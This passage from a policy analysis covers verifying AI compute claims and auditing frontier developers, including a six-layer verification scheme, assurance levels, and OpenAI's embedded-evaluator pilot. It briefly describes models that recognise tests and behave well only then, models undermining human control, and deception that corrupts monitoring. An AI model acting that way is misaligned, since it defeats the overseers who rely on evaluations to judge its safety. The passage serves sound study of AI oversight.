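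### Secure hardware and the six-layer scheme

If chips could keep a trustworthy record of their computations, an auditor would need less outside evidence. In one design, a secure processor beside each AI chip copies parts of its memory and checks them against the declared work. A casing destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. They expected most of the other technical methods to need years of research.

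*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting the recorder at the edge of the data centre instead. A gateway would hash and time-stamp everything that enters or leaves, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The design is still an outline, and it covers only data centres the verifier already knows about.

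*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six layers of verification, since each method has weaknesses. Each layer would eventually be able to check compliance alone, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The scheme would check both that declared work is what the operator claims and that no undeclared work took place.

| Layer | What it would do | What stands in the way |
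|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record their own activity | Needs better designs that chipmakers adopt; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data between chips and compare it with declared work | Needs suitable devices, methods of analysis and a trusted cluster |
| Power and other sensors | Verifiers re-run declared work and check that it adds up to the measured total | Needs sensors, a trusted cluster and ways to spot records designed to fool a re-run |
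| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers expose violations | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Other parties cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think that the three staff and intelligence layers could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. They expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and had not been formally peer reviewed.

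The benefit of using several layers depends on how independent they are. If two layers each have a 30% chance of missing a hidden run and fail independently, both miss it 9% of the time. But network taps and power sensors would both need a trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a developer who corrupted that cluster could make both layers fail together.

The scheme is meant for rival governments, which can spend far more on cheating than a company can. A regulator checking a developer might manage with simpler tools. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that does not exist yet. An auditor who can count the chips, get billing records from the cloud provider, question staff in private and repeat random parts of a run can test a declared figure reasonably well. Ruling out an undeclared run is much harder, because the auditor has to account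 for nearly every chip-hour.

### What a correct figure leaves unknown about risk

Even a perfectly verified compute figure is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep getting the same ability from less compute, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Fine-tuning can greatly improve a specific skill with little extra compute. A finished model can also perform better if it uses more time on each answer, which does not count as training. Compute predicts average performance across many tasks fairly well, but it does not reliably predict performance on any one task, such as helping someone make a weapon.

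The compute figure also does not cover a developer's safeguards or who can use the model. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about rules in general: verifying that a model stayed under a compute limit does not establish that the limit makes anyone safer.

Erben and colleagues would therefore use compute mainly to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the current one would also catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the existing threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The AI Act also lets the Commission apply the stricter rules to models below the threshold that turn out to be dangerous, but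 the Commission would need evidence of what those models can do.

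## Access, expertise and payment: what AI audits could take from financial audits

Accountants record every transaction twice. When a company sells goods for €1,000, its revenue rises by €1,000, and either its cash or the amount its customers owe rises by the same amount. Anyone who invents a sale must therefore also invent the cash or the debt. An auditor can check the cash with the bank or the debt with the customer, which is how Wirecard's missing cash finally came to light.

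Safety claims have no equivalent of double-entry bookkeeping, so a developer that runs a test five times and reports only the best result leaves no discrepancy elsewhere in its figures. The meaning of a test result is also open to dispute. A high score on questions about dangerous microbes may mean that a model could help someone build a weapon, or only that it knows a lot of microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of frontier developers, raises this problem and adds that small changes in a question's wording can change the result. It acknowledges that there are no technical standards for such tests, which makes it hard to compare results from different assessors.

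Financial accounts describe a year that has ended, so an audit opinion on them does not go out of date, whereas a safety claim is partly a prediction about a system that the developer keeps changing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, for example after a developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. They want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be before a conclusion lapses, so auditors would need a new kind of materiality threshold.

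### Which claims resemble accounts

Some AI claims are much closer to accounts than others.

| Claim | What would settle it | Nearest equivalent in company accounts |
|---|---|---|
| "We used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train this model" | A counting rule, plus chip and cloud records | A bank balance |
| "We had four safety incidents" | A definition of an incident, internal logs and reports from outsiders | A list of lawsuits |
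| "We ran the promised test before release" | Dated test records for the right version of the model | Compliance with the terms of a loan |
| "Our filters block 99% of harmful requests" | A repeat of the test, if people agree on which requests to use | An estimate of how many customers will pay |
| "The model is safe" | Nothing that experts agree on | A forecast that the company will survive |

An auditor could check the first three claims with methods that financial auditors already use, although completeness would still be hard to check. The incident count also needs an agreed definition of an incident. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI might honestly report a different number if it used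 a different definition.

Financial auditors do worst on the kind of claim at the bottom of the table, as in the British findings on impairment, which depends on forecasts. An AI auditor would do better to state which tests it ran, on which version, and what it could not examine than to certify that a model is safe.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor may see and how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion.

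| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can examine | What the audit could establish | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, including their written reasoning; a few internal documents; key staff | Standard tests reveal no obvious dangerous abilities | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undeclared training runs; deliberate concealment |
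| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; compute and decision records; staff in several departments | The developer ran its tests as described and followed its own release rule | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any system, process or decision | No undeclared training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
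| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | The developer complied, even if it was trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. As of January 2026, it judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. Some of its authors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from demand for audits, though they also know the work better than most.

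The important difference is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. This is enough to catch a careless developer, but a developer could still pass if a third party confirmed its false claims, as Wirecard's trustee did. The Illinois law does not specify which level its audits must reach. A level 2 audit would cost at least as much as the maximum fine for a first violation.

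### Why testing from outside supports weaker conclusions

With black-box access, an auditor sends requests to a model and reads its answers. Gray-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access lets the auditor examine the model's parameters and internal calculations, or even retrain it.

Suppose an auditor with black-box access sends 3,000 requests for help with a crime, and the model refuses them all. If these are a random sample of what criminals would ask, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the model complies with fewer than one such request in 1,000, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. If criminals send a million requests a year, the model could still give up to 1,000 harmful answers.

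An auditor's sample of test requests is unlikely to be representative, because real criminals may be more inventive than the auditor. The model may also detect that it is being tested. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, it will pass whether the auditor sends 3,000 requests or 3 million, and the auditor will learn little about how it behaves otherwise.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, gives three reasons for not relying on tests of a finished model. First, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Second, a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it. The Hugging Face attack happened at that stage, so a test just before release would have come too late. Third, the danger depends on the developer's own procedures, such as whether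 its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm, and an auditor cannot learn about these by questioning the model.

Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor may test the wrong model. A developer has many models at once, including unreleased ones and versions with weaker safeguards for particular customers, so the auditor may see only the best-behaved one. To find out the worst a model could do, an auditor needs a version without safeguards, which the public never gets. Access to compute records can help the auditor notice a model the developer didn't mention.

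Researchers still cannot reliably read a model's aims from its parameters, so company records may be more useful than white-box access for checking many claims. If a developer says it never rewarded a model for deceiving its supervisors, the best evidence is the record of what the developer rewarded during training.

### What OpenAI opened to evaluators in November 2026

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations that would work with the company.

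Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit.

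The evaluators may receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, but they won't see everything an employee sees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it interviews, and that OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A critic in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, says none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such work exist yet.

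The publication terms are better than the interview terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which gives readers some of what they get from a financial auditor's qualified opinion.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers would then know that a claim was in doubt, but perhaps not what the employee had said. Financial auditors also treat unsupported remarks with caution, but they can usually ask for documents that would confirm or refute them.

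As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Checking this was the first task that Dario Amodei gave evaluators in the September pledge that Altman copied, and Illinois will make such checks compulsory.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have valid reasons to limit access. Someone who stole a model could run it without its safeguards. An evaluator that works for several developers might reveal one company's methods to another, even unintentionally. Privacy law and export controls also restrict access to some material.

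The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment "where appropriate", to complement internal work and not replace it. It says outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests because the tests depend on company secrets or on equipment that the developer can't safely share. It also cites the cost of outside assessment and the small number of qualified assessors. Its report describes developers bringing in assessors at the times and levels of depth most likely to produce useful results.

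The practical objections are reasonable, but they don't justify letting developers decide when and how thoroughly they are audited. A company that could choose when its accounts were audited, and how closely, would avoid scrutiny in difficult years. Financial auditors also read unpublished results and merger plans, so secrecy alone doesn't justify refusing an auditor access.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors borrow methods from companies that need to share secrets. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" can study confidential documents without taking part in decisions where it could exploit them. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises using monitored computers, divide the most sensitive material among themselves, and face legal penalties for leaks.

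Monitored computers can also show the developer what the auditor is looking for. The paper therefore recommends test environments that also prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests. One such system uses secure areas of Nvidia chips to hide the model from the auditor and the questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

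If a developer still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference. KPMG did something similar in its special audit of Wirecard. This remedy costs almost nothing and needs no new technology, but the auditor needs the right to publish the refusal.

### Who has the expertise

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI at specialised nonprofits and government institutes in late 2025. They estimate that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR's recent $71 million in commitments is less than 1% of that amount.

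The field is growing quickly. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. But embedded work needs many people. If six developers each had a six-person team, the size of Apollo's, working all year on each of four subjects, evaluators would need 144 people, not counting those who examine cybersecurity or train new staff. A field of a few hundred specialists might manage that, but it would have few people left for anything else. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect evaluators to manage broad coverage at the lower levels of assurance but not at the highest ones.

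#### Public audit offices and government institutes

Public audit offices have some experience auditing algorithms, mainly those that governments use. Offices in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have written joint guidance on auditing machine learning. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that only three met all of its basic requirements. The algorithms were much simpler than a frontier model, and the court had a legal right to the records. The New York State Comptroller's review of how rules on hiring tools were enforced also took less technical skill than testing the tools would have.

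An audit office that wanted to examine a frontier developer would need people who can test large models, and would have to compete with the developer's salaries to hire them. It would also need new legal powers, since its usual right to trace public money doesn't cover a private company's training records.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because they think governments will struggle to recruit and keep enough experts. Their own figures cast some doubt on this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, making it much larger than METR or Apollo. A government can evidently build a specialist institute if it funds one, but few have done so on that scale.

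#### Specialists, contractors and accounting firms

In-house specialists at a public institute gain knowledge from each developer they audit and do not rely on developers for business. But an institute is unlikely to employ every kind of expert it needs. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, described by Jefferson Public Radio, list skills from cybersecurity to mental health and recommend that auditors also examine the incentives inside the company.

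Contracted experts can fill these gaps. A biologist might spend a month on one dangerous ability without needing to understand the developer's accounts or computer systems. However, if five contractors each examine one part, they may all miss a danger that arises from how the parts interact. Brundage and colleagues would therefore make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit.

Accounting firms know how to sample records, test internal controls and handle confidential documents, so they could probably check incident lists, compute records and compliance with a safety framework without much retraining. They are less suited to judging whether a biology test measures anything useful. They may also have the same commercial conflict as Accenture.

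For now, the best arrangement is probably to make an accounting firm or public institute responsible for the records and specialist evaluators responsible for the tests. If a large firm only signed off on a small evaluator's work, its well-known name would add little assurance. Each party should have to sign for the work it did.

### Who should pay

#### Developers

Developers can pay auditors immediately, without a new law or institution, which is why Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. The strongest objection is that clients can choose a lenient auditor. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

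Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client are hard to meet in a market as small as frontier AI. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An evaluator that earned all of its income equally from six frontier developers would get almost 17% from each. To meet the 15% limit, it would need at least seven such clients or income from work outside frontier AI.

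#### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would raise $20 million, enough for about 20 level 2 audits at the lowest estimated price. If the pool also assigned the auditors, developers could no longer choose a lenient one, and the arrangement would come closest to the Gujarat reform.

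Who runs the pool matters, because developers who control it can choose lenient auditors together instead of separately. There may also be too few qualified evaluators to assign them at random, and each assignment would probably have to last several years, as with audits of financial accounts.

#### Public funding

A public institute does not depend on developers for money, but a government that dislikes its findings can cut its budget, just as it can cut a public audit office's. Fixing the budget for several years would help, though a parliament could still change it. Brundage and colleagues also worry about concentrating too much power over AI in governments, which already make and enforce the rules.

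#### Insurers

An insurer that covers a developer's losses has a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately, so it might hire a strict auditor and charge a careless developer more. Brundage and colleagues consider this arrangement natural, and one of their organisations, the AI Underwriting Company, works in this market.

But if a policy covers $1 billion and a disaster costs $50 billion, the insurer has no direct financial reason to care about the other $49 billion. Insurers also lack records of past AI disasters to base prices on, and some have started to exclude AI-related harm. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance is better suited to ordinary losses from using AI than to the most uncertain risks of developing it. Insurers could pay for useful audits of customer-service systems and still leave catastrophic risk largely unexamined.

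#### Donations

METR avoids payment from developers by relying on donors, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that this does not make evaluators independent. It examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, and finds that many have links to the same donors and that people move between the organisations and the AI industry.

The Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard doesn't cover recent employment or pending job offers, and lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret. He also argues that it can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access.

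*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a similar complaint about personal ties. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

None of this shows that METR softened a particular finding, and its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey is evidence that it can be strict. Excluding everyone with a past connection to the industry would leave very few experts. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which lead auditors own no shares in the developer, other team members disclose theirs, and recent employees work only on narrow technical questions.

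None of these payment models guarantees access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. A law could guarantee access for a fixed term, or a developer could sign a contract that it cannot end early without an independent arbitrator's approval.

### Which audit features could carry over

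For each audit feature, the table compares evidence from other fields with AI rules in force or signed by December 2026. The Gujarat experiment tested the first three features only in combination.

| Feature | Evidence from other audits | Do AI rules provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the audited organisation appoints the auditor | Strong as part of the Gujarat package | Mostly no. Illinois lets developers choose; the European Commission may appoint its own experts |
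| Someone other than the audited organisation pays | Strong as part of the Gujarat package; weak on its own | No general rule. California bars state-recognised verifiers from charging fees that depend on the result |
| Backchecks | Strong as part of the Gujarat package; Austria's second audits also exposed errors | No requirement. The European Commission may run its own tests |
| Inspection of auditors | Moderate. Investors trusted accounts more, but some bank estimates became less accurate | Barely. California will recognise and register auditors, but no American law requires regular inspection of their work on frontier models |
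| Power to demand documents | Moderate. Austrian parties corrected their reports, but there was no comparison group | Partly. Illinois guarantees auditors access to materials but does not mention the model; the European Commission can request both |
| Confirmation by third parties | Moderate to strong. Danes rarely evaded tax on income that others reported, but chance did not decide who had such income | No. No rule in this comparison makes auditors confirm compute with chip suppliers or cloud providers |
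| Sanctions | Moderate. Brazilian corruption fell after audits, probably because officials feared punishment | Yes, but unevenly. Illinois fines reach $3 million, EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, and the White House accord has none |
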